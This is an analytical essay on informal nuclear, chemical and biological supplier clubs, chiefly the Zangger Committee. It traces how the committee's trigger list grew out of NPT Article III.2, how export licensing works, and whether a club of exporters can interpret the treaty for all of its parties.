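# Informal supplier clubs beside binding treaties: the Zangger Committee and the Australia Group

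## The treaties, the supplier clubs and how export licensing works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are the three main treaties against weapons of mass destruction. The NPT, in force since 1970, confines nuclear weapons to the five states that had tested one before 1967. The BWC, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for its members, and the CWC, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for its members. Each treaty also has an access clause, which promises members peaceful technology, trade or cooperation in the same field.

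Alongside these treaties, exporting states run supplier clubs, informal groups that agree on common export controls without a treaty of their own. The Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) cover nuclear goods, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. Governments outside the clubs have long objected that a minority of exporters decides who may buy goods that the treaties promised to everyone. Club members reply that without the controls, sellers would lack the confidence to trade in sensitive goods. The same dispute could arise over the specialised chips used to train and run AI models if states ever sign an AI treaty that promises its members a share of the benefits.

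### What the treaties forbid, and who checks

The NPT has 191 parties, by the count of the Greek newspaper To Vima. Its text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, which must not receive, make or seek nuclear weapons. They must also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards are called full-scope because they cover all the nuclear material in a country, not only a particular imported item. Under Article III.2, no party may supply a non-nuclear-weapon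 state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and includes a pledge to share the technology. Safeguards depend on inspectors having access, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reports that the agency has had no access to some key Iranian facilities since June 2025.

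Members of the CWC must never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies this. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses, so the treaty sorts its scheduled chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, Schedule 2 those with some legitimate uses but no large commercial production, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in bulk. Members declare the plants that handle them, and inspectors visit. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, and the destruction of all 72,304 tons of declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, but its government went on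 using chemical weapons and hiding part of its programme. Any member may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none ever has. The CWC's export rule also names the goods it covers. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals with the four non-members (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan). The treaty's access clause is Article XI.

The BWC was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological or toxin weapons, or help anyone else to get them, and Article X promises them exchange and cooperation in peaceful biology. Nobody verifies any of it. The Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit (2025), in a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East, counts 189 parties to the treaty and no international organisation to implement it. The unit itself is an office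 in Geneva that the members decided in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four. A state that suspects a violation can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, where any permanent member can veto the request. Members also send each other yearly reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, and 113 of them did so for 2024, a record. Since 2023 a working group has been discussing verification, among much else. CBW Events (2026) lists a further session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before the group reports to a review conference in 2027. (A review conference is a periodic meeting at which all parties assess how a treaty is working, normally by consensus.)

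The three treaties give exporters very different amounts of guidance. The CWC includes lists of chemicals. The NPT has a rule about equipment but doesn't define the equipment, and the BWC bans helping weapons programmes without listing any items.

### How an export licence works

States apply these treaty articles to individual shipments through national export licensing. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to set up and enforce such controls, whether or not they belong to a supplier club. Safeguards inspectors check nuclear material that a country has declared, while licensing officials review goods before they leave the exporter's territory.

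Dual-use goods have both ordinary civilian uses and uses in a weapons programme. One example is the turboexpander, a machine that chills gas by letting it expand through a turbine. Plants that liquefy hydrogen or helium use turboexpanders, but a plant that makes heavy water can use them too, and heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium and produce plutonium.

A firm that wants to sell a dual-use item abroad first checks its government's control list, which names the goods whose export needs permission. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) base theirs on the lists the group agrees. Before adding a dual-use item, according to the NSG, participants ask whether proliferators have sought it and whether controlling it is feasible and useful. The entries are narrow. In 2025 participants lowered the range of outlet temperatures in the turboexpander entry to match how the machines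 run, and added helium to the entry, according to slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). A machine outside the entry normally needs no licence under it. But under the "catch-all" rule of 2004, governments should require permission even for unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear explosive.

If the machine is on the list, the firm applies to its own government, usually to an office in a trade or economics ministry. It states what it is selling, to whom, and what the buyer will do with it.

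Officials then check the end user, meaning whoever will run the machine, not a trading company in between. They check whether the plant exists, whether a plant of that kind would need this model, and whether the buyer has ties to a weapons programme. For goods made specially for nuclear use, the buyer's government must also give formal assurances that the goods will be used peacefully and physically protected against theft, and that the most sensitive items won't be resold to a third country without the supplier's consent. Under the NSG's guidelines since 1994, a government should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation, whatever treaties the buyer's country has joined, including the NPT.

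Another check depends directly on the club. NSG governments notify each other when they refuse a dual-use sale, and the others have agreed not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused. After consulting, they can still approve it.

Finally, the office grants the licence, grants it with conditions or refuses it. Conditions may restrict the machine to a stated site and use, or forbid re-export. In nuclear trade, the most important condition is safeguards. Since 1992, NSG participants have required full-scope safeguards before they supply specially designed nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state. India has had an exception since 2008.

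A listed good can still be sold, but the exporter must first apply for a licence. In its account of its own work, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the NSG says that few NPT parties have ever been refused a listed item, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the exporters' description of their own conduct, and it leaves out firms that never apply because they expect a refusal.

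Governments, not the clubs, grant or refuse export licences. The NSG takes no collective decisions on applications, and Australia Group participants keep "sovereign control" over licensing and judge the risks for themselves, according to the chair's statement from the Australia Group (2026). One country can therefore approve an application that another would refuse. The clubs harmonise the list and the conditions, partly for commercial reasons. If one country requires safeguards on a reactor part and its competitor doesn't, the strict country loses the order and the buyer gets the part anyway.

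### Three clubs, and two kinds of club

The figures below come from the clubs' own documents: the Zangger Committee's working paper of March 2026 in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants*, and the Australia Group statement of June 2026.

| Club | Founded | Related treaty | Membership in 2026 | What is listed | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
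| Zangger Committee | 1971 | NPT, Article III.2 | 39 states | Nuclear material; equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use | Informal; decisions not legally binding |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | NPT and regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties | 48 governments | Largely the same goods, plus related technology and dual-use goods | Voluntary guidelines; no founding treaty |
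| Australia Group | 1985 | CWC and BWC | 42 countries and the EU | Certain chemicals and biological agents; dual-use production equipment and related technology | Informal; each participant controls its own licensing |

All 39 members of the Zangger Committee, including China and Russia, also belong to the NSG, which has nine other members: Brazil, Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia. About one in five of the NPT's 191 parties belongs to the Zangger Committee, and about one in four belongs to the NSG. Many governments outside the Australia Group use its lists in their own law, and in 2025 Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would adhere to its rules without joining.

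None of the clubs can punish a member. *Zangger Committee (ZAC)*, a profile by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the committee as a voluntary association with no formal mechanism to enforce compliance, and the same is true of the other two. The rules become binding in a country when its government writes them into export law, and a company that then ships without a licence commits an offence there. Departing from a club guideline does not in itself break a treaty.

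The clubs differ in the basis for their rules. A treaty-anchored club has the stated task of carrying out a particular treaty clause, and all its members belong to that treaty. A free-standing club's rules are based on its members' own policy and need no treaty clause as their source. The Zangger Committee is treaty-anchored because all its members are NPT parties and its stated purpose is to serve as the "faithful interpreter" of Article III.2. Its best-known product, the trigger list, names the nuclear goods whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards.

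The NSG is independent of the NPT, although its participants like to stress the connection. Its early meetings, which followed India's nuclear test of 1974, included states that had not joined the treaty. The group also controls technology, such as reactor designs, and dual-use goods. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*, told the NPT's review conference that the group works to reinforce the objectives of Article III.2, but that the article does not cover technology or dual-use goods.

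The Australia Group is harder to classify, but on the definitions here it counts as free-standing. It began work twelve years before the CWC entered into force, so its chemical controls cannot have originated in that treaty. Its stated principal objective is to keep exports from contributing to the spread of chemical and biological weapons, an aim governments could pursue without any treaty. It resembles a treaty-anchored group because all its participants belong to both the BWC and the CWC, and the Australia Group's *Objectives of the Group* presents licensing as a help in implementing specific articles of each.

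The classification matters when a sale is refused. Suppose the buyer wants the turboexpander for a civilian heavy-water plant in a country that belongs to the NPT and has all its nuclear material under safeguards. A US official who refuses the sale can cite Article I, which bars the United States from helping another state in any way to acquire nuclear weapons. The buyer can cite Article IV, in which the United States undertook to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment for peaceful nuclear energy. Both would be citing the treaty correctly, but the control-list entry that brought the sale before the official came from an agreement among 48 governments, not from either article. This raises the question of when such a club's rules implement a treaty and when they restrict trade the treaty promised.

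## How the Zangger Committee turned NPT Article III.2 into a list of goods

Of the three clubs, the Zangger Committee has the best claim to be carrying out a treaty, because its whole list is supposed to follow from Article III.2 of the NPT, a single sentence of fewer than 60 words. To produce a list that a customs officer can use, exporters had to decide many things that the treaty's drafters had not.

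### The sentence, phrase by phrase

The promise binds "each State Party to the Treaty", so it applies equally to Fiji and the United States, though only countries with nuclear goods to sell will ever have to act on it.

Article III.2 covers two groups of goods. Part (a) is nuclear material, which the treaty calls "source or special fissionable material". Source material is natural or depleted uranium, or thorium. Special fissionable material, which needs less processing for use in a bomb, is plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233. The NPT defines neither term, so exporters borrowed the definitions in the IAEA's founding statute. Part (b) is equipment and non-nuclear material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material. There was no ready-made definition of "especially designed or prepared". A uranium centrifuge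 clearly qualifies and a lorry that carries uranium clearly doesn't, but competent engineers could disagree about pumps, steel vessels, graphite and heavy water.

Article III.2 covers supply to "any non-nuclear-weapon State", whether or not that state has joined the treaty. India and Pakistan count as non-nuclear-weapon states because of the treaty's 1967 cut-off date, although both have nuclear weapons.

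The word "unless" means that an exporter may sell any of these goods if the nuclear material involved is "subject to the safeguards required by this article". The safeguards apply to the material, not to the equipment. If Canada sells a reactor vessel, the treaty requires inspection of the fuel that goes into the vessel and the plutonium that forms there.

Article III.1 requires non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty to accept full-scope safeguards. Fritz Schmidt, then the committee's chair, argued at the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls* (1999) that Article III.2 must therefore require the same of buyers outside the treaty. Otherwise, he reasoned, the drafters would have given outsiders easier terms than members. It's a good argument, but the committee's written conditions require safeguards only on the supplied goods and the nuclear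 material connected with them. In October 2000 members were still considering full-scope safeguards as a future policy, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2000).

Article III.2 also leaves practical questions open, such as when inspections must begin, whether it covers exports of only a few grams, and what happens when the buyer resells the goods.

### Fifteen states in Vienna

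Exporting countries soon began discussing these gaps. Alec Baer said at the same 1999 seminar that seventeen Western countries had met informally in July 1970, four months after the NPT entered into force. The committee itself first met on 11 March 1971. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired its meetings in Vienna, and the group took his name.

According to the Zangger Committee's (2026) paper for that year's review conference, members wanted to agree on what "especially designed or prepared" meant and on conditions of sale that would meet the treaty's obligation "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Without an agreed definition, orders would tend to go to whichever supplier read the treaty most loosely. In *Submission from Cumes to Bowen*, the Australian official Cumes (1972) recommended membership partly because he expected the committee to help prevent competitive pressure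 from undermining the safeguards that individual suppliers had arranged with their customers.

Britain worked to keep the list as short as possible. *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991* (2023), an online summary of British Foreign Office papers, describes a British preference for goods that were easy to recognise and essential to running a reactor. This covered complete reactors and their main components but excluded most coolant pumps and the casks used to ship spent fuel. A short list was easier to agree on, but *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, reports that it was described as the "lowest common denominator".

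Fifteen states attended a meeting on 12 February 1973: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. (The archive's summary, *Pages 13-17 from FCO 551200* (2023), gives the year as 1975, but the file is from 1973 and the chairman was still waiting for an official Soviet reaction.) France and the Soviet Union, both large exporters, were absent. France had refused to join either the NPT or the committee. The Soviet Union belonged to the treaty, but the Eastern bloc suspected what Baer called "some American trick".

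American diplomats therefore negotiated with the Soviet Union separately, on 26 and 27 February 1973 and again on 1 March. The Soviet side preferred written correspondence to discussion with the whole group, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 551200* (2023), but it brought its own list. *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* describes Soviet requests to clarify certain items in the committee's draft and to add others. The Soviet diplomats also agreed with the idea of model provisions for future safeguards agreements with countries outside the NPT. They wanted the IAEA's staff to insist on these provisions, and they looked for ways to avoid a divisive debate and a formal vote on the agency's Board of Governors. The provisions mattered because a supplier can only demand safeguards that the IAEA has an agreement to carry out.

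The committee now dates its consensus to 1972, but the two memoranda that contain it are dated 14 August 1974, according to the committee's 1990 history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book. Members evidently agreed on the substance about two years before they published the text, and they spent part of that time bringing in the Soviet Union.

Members exchanged notes instead of signing a joint document, each declaring that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law. On 22 August 1974, ten governments also wrote to the IAEA's director general: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The agency circulated the letters on 3 September as information circular 209 (INFCIRC/209), titled *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), and the list has carried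 that number since.

The letters were nearly identical. Eight governments tied their decision to their commitment under Article III.2. The Dutch and West German letters came with the same memoranda but did not mention such a commitment, because neither country had yet ratified the NPT. The United States added that it already required safeguards on more goods than the list contained.

According to Stewart, Charles Van Doren, a US official, later told British counterparts that tying the list to the treaty had made the committee's approach unacceptable to exporters such as France. In retrospect, he thought broader wording might have been wiser.

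### Two memoranda and three conditions

Memorandum A covers nuclear material, which is part (a) of Article III.2. It requires safeguards to apply as soon as the buyer's country takes responsibility for the material, and at the latest when the material arrives. A country can receive up to 500 kg of natural uranium or 1,000 kg of thorium a year without triggering the procedure.

Memorandum B covers part (b), and its annex describes each of the goods. In 1974 these were reactors and certain reactor parts, heavy water and pure graphite, plants that make reactor fuel, plants that extract plutonium and uranium from used fuel (reprocessing plants), and equipment for enriching uranium.

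The two memoranda contain three conditions of supply for a sale to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT:

1. Nobody may divert the supplied nuclear material, or any that the supplied equipment processes, uses or produces, to nuclear explosives.
2. An agreement with the IAEA must place that material under safeguards. The supplied equipment must fall under the agreement as well, which goes a step beyond the treaty's own words.
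3. The buyer may not re-export the goods to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards on them.

These conditions matter most for countries outside the NPT because members have already met them. Japan has all its nuclear material under safeguards, as Article III.1 requires, so a supplier that sells it a reactor vessel does not need to ask for new inspections. Countries outside the treaty, today mainly India, Israel and Pakistan, may have accepted no inspections or only inspections of particular plants.

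The committee's publications are not quite consistent about which buyers the conditions cover. Its 2026 paper applies them to buyers outside the treaty, while the Zangger Committee's *History*, a page on its website, applies them to non-nuclear-weapon states in general. Schmidt offered a way to reconcile the two, saying that Article III.2 covers sales to all non-nuclear-weapon states but that the question of verification may not arise for those that already have full-scope safeguards. He traced the confusion to the committee's annual returns, confidential reports in which members tell each other every April what they have exported to countries outside the treaty. Because the returns leave out other sales, he said, people assumed that the rules did too.

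A treaty member that buys listed goods does take on one duty, which is to use the trigger list when it decides on re-exports. Suppose Canada sells reactor pressure tubes to Mexico, which belongs to the NPT but not to the committee. Mexico accepts no new inspections, but if it later wants to sell the tubes to Pakistan, it should treat them as trigger-list goods and require safeguards on the material in the Pakistani reactor. A list that 39 states maintain can therefore affect the export decisions of countries that had no part in writing it.

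Each government reserves the right to interpret the procedures at its own discretion and to control goods that are not on the list, which affects how much legal weight the list can have.

### How members revise the list

Members call changes to the list "clarifications", which implies that Article III.2 already covered the goods. The process starts with the members whose industries make the equipment, which Schmidt called the technology holders. They meet outside the committee and bring it their result. The full membership then adopts it by consensus, so any member can block a change. The chair sends the new text to the IAEA for publication.

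The committee's 2026 paper contains the full sequence, and the main steps are these:

| Date | Change to the list | Technology behind it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Heavy-water plants; a few items of enrichment equipment | The 1974 list had covered heavy water but not the plants that make it |
| February 1984 | Detail on gas centrifuges | A decade of progress in enriching uranium by spinning it as a gas |
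| August 1985 | Detail on reprocessing | Equipment for extracting plutonium from used fuel |
| February 1990 | Parts for gaseous diffusion | An older way to enrich uranium, by forcing the gas through porous barriers |
| May 1992 | Specific equipment for heavy-water plants | General advances in nuclear technology |
| April 1994 | Aerodynamic, chemical, ion-exchange, laser, plasma and electromagnetic enrichment; more coolant pumps | Alternatives to centrifuges and diffusion |
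| May 1996 | Updated entries on reactors, fuel fabrication and heavy water | New equipment in existing kinds of plant |
| March 2000 | Uranium conversion | The chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment or for fuel |
| February 2008 | Valves for centrifuge plants; more on isotope separation | Supporting parts of an enrichment plant |
| February 2020 | Graphite for non-reactor use excluded; wider entries for opening and dissolving used fuel | Lasers and peeling machines as alternatives to mechanical shears |
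| November 2025 | Three more heavy-water processes; one instrument removed; a note on deuterium | Newer ways to make and purify heavy water |

Much of this growth comes from a change in what members thought a buyer might do, and new inventions explain only part of it. The 1974 list often covered complete plants but few of their parts, and Schmidt recalled that members had thought this would be enough to hinder secret programmes. But a buyer that cannot get a complete plant can try to buy one in pieces. In 1974 the members counted only two pieces of equipment as specially made for reprocessing, a machine that chops up used fuel and a tank for dissolving it. The 1990 version, the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), has six entries and even covers storage vessels with a maximum diameter of 175 mm. (Narrow vessels keep a plutonium solution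 from starting a chain reaction.) The internal structures of a reactor vessel, which members left off in 1974 because they thought it unlikely that anyone would sell them separately, now have their own entry.

The list has moved far from the British preference for brevity, as the entry on coolant pumps shows. The first version covered only pumps for liquid-metal coolant, which few reactors use. In 1994 the members extended the entry to pumps for water-cooled reactors, which are more common.

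The committee also removes goods from the list. In November 2025 it deleted infrared analysers, instruments used in heavy-water plants. The covering letter to the current list, the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), bases the deletion on the treaty's wording, stating that the analysers in such plants "are not especially designed or prepared for heavy water production". Applying the same test, the committee added columns packed with a catalyst for exchanging hydrogen isotopes in the same revision, because the newer processes depend on them.

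### A worked example: deuterium and heavy water

Deuterium is hydrogen with an extra neutron, and heavy water is water made with it. Neither is nuclear material. If Article III.2 covers them, it is because heavy water helps a reactor turn natural uranium into plutonium, which makes it "material especially designed or prepared" for producing special fissionable material. The phrase fits awkwardly because heavy water for a reactor can be identical to heavy water for a drug company, whereas an engineer can tell from a reactor vessel's design what it is for.

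The members dealt with this in 1974 by limiting the entry by purpose and amount. It covered deuterium and its compounds "for use in a nuclear reactor" once a country received more than 200 kg of deuterium atoms in twelve months. Heavy water is one-fifth deuterium by weight, so the threshold was about a tonne of heavy water. The entry also set a minimum concentration of one deuterium atom per 5,000 hydrogen atoms, but that is so close to the level in ordinary water that it excludes very little.

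The United States went further than the list. From 1978 its Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed all exports of deuterium, whatever their intended use. The commission's *Updates on the Export of Deuterium* (2021) describes growing demand from makers of advanced electronics, drugs, solvents and lamps, and from medical researchers who use deuterium as a tracer. A general licence let American firms ship up to 10 kg at a time and 200 kg a year to most countries, but a growing number of firms needed to ship more and had to apply for a specific licence. Almost all the deuterium was going to non-nuclear users, and the commission knew of no diversion to illicit purposes. In December 2021 it kept control of exports for reactor use and transferred control of the rest to the Department of Commerce. One of its arguments was that other suppliers, following the Zangger and NSG lists, already limited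 their controls to reactor use.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) amended the corresponding section of its own list in July 2023, according to its *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023). The Zangger Committee followed in November 2025 with a new note. Under the note, the exporting government determines whether a shipment is for use in a nuclear reactor, and if it isn't, the entry does not apply. The entry had already mentioned reactor use for 51 years, so the note mainly makes the exclusion explicit and clarifies who has to decide.

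Suppose three Indian buyers each want 1,500 kg of heavy water in the same year from a supplier in a member state, and each order is treated as if it were the country's only one. Each order contains about 300 kg of deuterium, well over the threshold.

The first buyer is a power company that wants to run a reactor. The entry and all three conditions apply. India must promise that the material used or produced in that reactor will not go into explosives, IAEA safeguards must cover that material, and the heavy water may not be re-exported to another country outside the NPT without safeguards there. If the company needed only 900 kg, the shipment would contain about 180 kg of deuterium and fall below the threshold.

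The second buyer makes computer chips, so the entry does not apply. The supplier's government may still require an ordinary dual-use licence, as the US Department of Commerce can.

The third buyer is a fusion laboratory that wants deuterium as fuel. The entry does not apply here either, because the trigger list defines a nuclear reactor by its fission chain reaction and expressly excludes fusion reactors.

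The licensing officer has to trust the buyer's account of how the heavy water will be used, which is a weak point. Heavy water can be stored, and a chip maker's stock would work in a reactor. The list was meant to describe goods, but this entry depends on their intended use. Graphite raises the same difficulty, and the members have changed that entry more. The 1974 version covered reactor-grade graphite for any purpose, but only above 30 tonnes a year, while the current one covers it only for reactor use, but from 1 kg upwards.

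### Where the treaty's words stop

Americium and neptunium are metals that form in reactor fuel, and in principle both could fuel a nuclear explosive. In 2000 the United States was considering additional controls on them. According to the U.S. Department of State, the committee's members agreed at their October meeting that year that both materials fell outside Article III.2 and so could not go on the trigger list. This was probably because the definition of special fissionable material, borrowed from the IAEA statute, names neither metal. The statute allows the agency's Board of Governors to add materials, but a committee of exporters has no such power. The decision is fairly strong evidence that members treat the treaty's wording as a real limit, since they kept both metals off the list even though one member took the danger seriously.

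Equipment for enriching plutonium came up at the same meeting, but a working group led by Sweden had not agreed on it. The wording was less of an obstacle here, since plutonium-239 is special fissionable material by definition. The current list covers plants that separate the isotopes of any special fissionable material, whereas the 1990 version covered only uranium.

Article III covers equipment but does not mention technology as such, and the committee left designs and know-how off its list, according to the National Security Archive. Dual-use goods do not qualify because they were not designed especially for nuclear work. *Pages 216-222 from FCO 177-101* (2023), a paper in the British files, expresses uncertainty about whether some of the items France suggested adding to the NSG's trigger list were dual-use. It points out that the Zangger Committee's mandate was to determine what was "especially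 designed or prepared".

Uranium conversion was a harder case. Conversion plants turn uranium into the chemical forms that later steps need, such as the gas that goes into centrifuges. Much of their equipment handles natural uranium, which is source material, so it is debatable whether the equipment serves the "processing, use or production" of special fissionable material. Schmidt said that members had to settle a legal question as well as a technical one: whether conversion fell within Article III.2 and the committee's mandate. The technology holders ended a long stalemate in February 1999, and the new section appeared in March 2000. Conversion is a necessary step towards enriched uranium, which is one defence of the section, but milling the ore is also necessary, and the list has no section on uranium mills.

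The list reaches furthest in covering plants that separate stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive and used in hospitals, laboratories and industry. A gas centrifuge plant that separates them can closely resemble one that enriches uranium. Members therefore apply the enrichment controls to several types of plant even when the operator does not plan to use them for uranium. By describing these controls as "complementary" to the ones on especially designed or prepared equipment, members come close to conceding that Article III.2 does not require them.

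## Whether a committee of suppliers can interpret a treaty for all its parties

Members of the Zangger Committee make two claims about their work that seem to conflict. In their paper for the 2026 review conference, they write that the committee "essentially contributes to the interpretation" of Article III.2 and so offers guidance to all NPT parties. They also write that the founders chose not to make their decisions legally binding, even on themselves. According to the committee's 1990 history, in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the understandings have "no status in international law".

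The two claims are compatible if "interpret" has its everyday meaning. A government can't obey a rule about equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use without deciding which equipment that is, and the 39 members have made this decision together. It is less clear whether their reading applies to the other 152 parties. If a firm in Indonesia, which belongs to the NPT but not to the committee, sold coolant pumps for a Pakistani reactor whose fuel is outside safeguards, Indonesia might have broken Article III.2, or it might only have ignored a list that other countries wrote.

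### How later conduct can settle a treaty's meaning

The rules for answering this are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. The convention does not apply to older treaties, and the NPT dates from 1968, but the same rules also apply as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Under Article 31, a reader starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Article 31(3) adds evidence from after the treaty's conclusion:

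- (a) any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it;
- (b) any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning.

In Article 31, "the parties" means all parties to the treaty, though they need not all have actively taken part in the practice. Conduct that shows the view of only some parties falls under Article 32, on supplementary means of interpretation. An interpreter must take Article 31 evidence into account but may disregard Article 32 evidence.

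In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished a set of conclusions on how to use such evidence. *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), a UN General Assembly resolution, takes note of the conclusions and annexes them, but does not make them law. Under conclusion 10, an agreement about a treaty's meaning need not be legally binding to count, so the committee's disclaimer does not disqualify its list. But the parties must share the understanding, know of it and accept it. Their silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". Later practice can narrow or widen the range of possible readings, but states have not generally accepted that it can amend a treaty.

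### Thirty-nine parties out of 191

The trigger list cannot by itself meet Article 31(3), because only 39 of the treaty's 191 parties have agreed to it. It can qualify under Article 32, which covers conduct by "one or more parties", if those parties are applying the treaty rather than pursuing a policy of their own. The International Law Commission's commentary (2018) notes that governments often protect people who do not qualify as refugees under the Refugee Convention. They don't claim that the convention requires this, so the practice is not evidence of what the convention means.

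Most committee members pass this test because their letters to the IAEA tie the list to their commitment under Article III.2, but three members chose not to make that link for one item. When the committee added plants that make heavy water in November 1977, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that such plants fell outside the legal scope of Article III.2 and that the new entry would implicitly modify it. According to the history in the IAEA's 1990 circular, they agreed to control the plants anyway, but on the basis of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. If a Swiss and a Canadian official had refused the same sale, only the Canadian refusal would therefore have been evidence of what the NPT means. The three objectors all co-sponsored the 2026 paper, which includes heavy-water production without reservation, so they have probably dropped the objection.

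The commission weighs a practice as evidence by how clear and specific it is, how consistently states repeat it, and how many of them take part. Few treaty practices are as specific as a list that gives the diameter of a storage vessel in millimetres, and members have kept it up for more than fifty years. The list is weakest on participation. The committee grew from 23 members in 1990 to 35 in 2000 and 39 in 2015, and it still has 39.

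The best reply is that most of the other parties have no nuclear goods to sell, so they never have to apply Article III.2. The commission accepts that the number of parties who must actively take part can vary with the treaty. If only exporters can practise a rule about exports, a committee that includes the United States, Russia, China and France covers much of the possible practice.

The commission cites a 2014 judgment on the maritime boundary between Peru and Chile, in which the International Court of Justice preferred practice close to a treaty's entry into force. By that standard, the original 1974 list has a better claim to interpret the treaty than the section on uranium conversion, which members added thirty years after the treaty took effect.

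The discretion each member government reserves extends to its own commitment under Article III.2, so the list looks more like an agreed minimum than a settled view of what that provision means.

### What the review conferences said

Review conferences are open to all NPT parties, so they could give the list the broad support that the committee lacks. Under the commission's conclusion 11, a conference decision, whatever its form, counts under Article 31(3) to the extent that it expresses agreement "in substance" on the treaty's meaning. The committee's 2026 paper reproduces the relevant passages up to 2022. In the table, a "committee text" comes from the conference's Main Committee II, which dealt with export controls, or from its working group.

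| Conference | Status of the text | Names the Zangger Committee? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final document | No | Notes that some suppliers have adopted "certain minimum, standard requirements" |
| 1980 | None agreed | – | – |
| 1985 | Final document | No | "Further improvement" of the list should take account of new technology |
| 1990 | Committee text; no final document | Yes | "Urges all States to adopt these requirements" |
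| 1995 | Committee text, with informal consensus | Yes | "Invites all States to consider applying these understandings" |
| 2000 | Final document | No, only in a draft | The list should "be reviewed from time to time"; supplier arrangements should be transparent |
| 2005 | None agreed | – | – |
| 2010 | Final document | No | Encourages use of "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines and understandings" |
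| 2015 | Chair's text; no final document | No | Repeats the 2010 encouragement |
| 2022 | Chair's text; no final document | No | Returns almost exactly to the wording of 1975 |

The 1985 sentence probably has the most legal content. It refers to a list of goods that require safeguards "in accordance with Article III (2)". The parties agreed by consensus that Article III.2 is applied through a list and that the list should change with technology, and they repeated this in 2000. This supports the committee's later additions, because under the commission's conclusion 8 such agreements can help show that the parties to a treaty intended a term's meaning to evolve. But neither conference approved any particular entry or gave the committee authority to write the list.

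The other passages are mostly invitations. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice considered comparable texts, guidelines on non-lethal research methods that members of the International Whaling Commission had approved by consensus. The court held that the guidelines called on states to consider whether such methods would be enough, but did not require them to avoid lethal methods whenever an alternative existed. Verbs such as "urges", "invites" and "encourages" are open to the same objection, because a party can decline an invitation without breaking the treaty.

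Even when delegates named the committee, they attached requests. In the 1990 text, they asked it to make sure that its requirements "do not hamper" parties from acquiring listed goods for peaceful nuclear energy. In the 1995 text, they called for wider participation in consultations on how suppliers formulate and review their guidelines. They would have had little reason to ask for that if they were content to let the exporters (39 now, fewer at the time) interpret the treaty for them.

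### New York, 2026

Committee members wanted the 2026 conference to go further. The Zangger Committee's *Procedures in relation to exports of nuclear materials* (2025), a working paper for the 2024 preparatory meeting, proposes text for the final document. In it, the conference would "endorse the importance" of the committee in guiding parties on Article III.2 and invite all states to adopt the memoranda as minimal standards for "any nuclear cooperation". The texts of 1990 and 1995 had concerned only trade with non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. The last preparatory meeting, in May 2025, ended without recommendations, as Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* reports.

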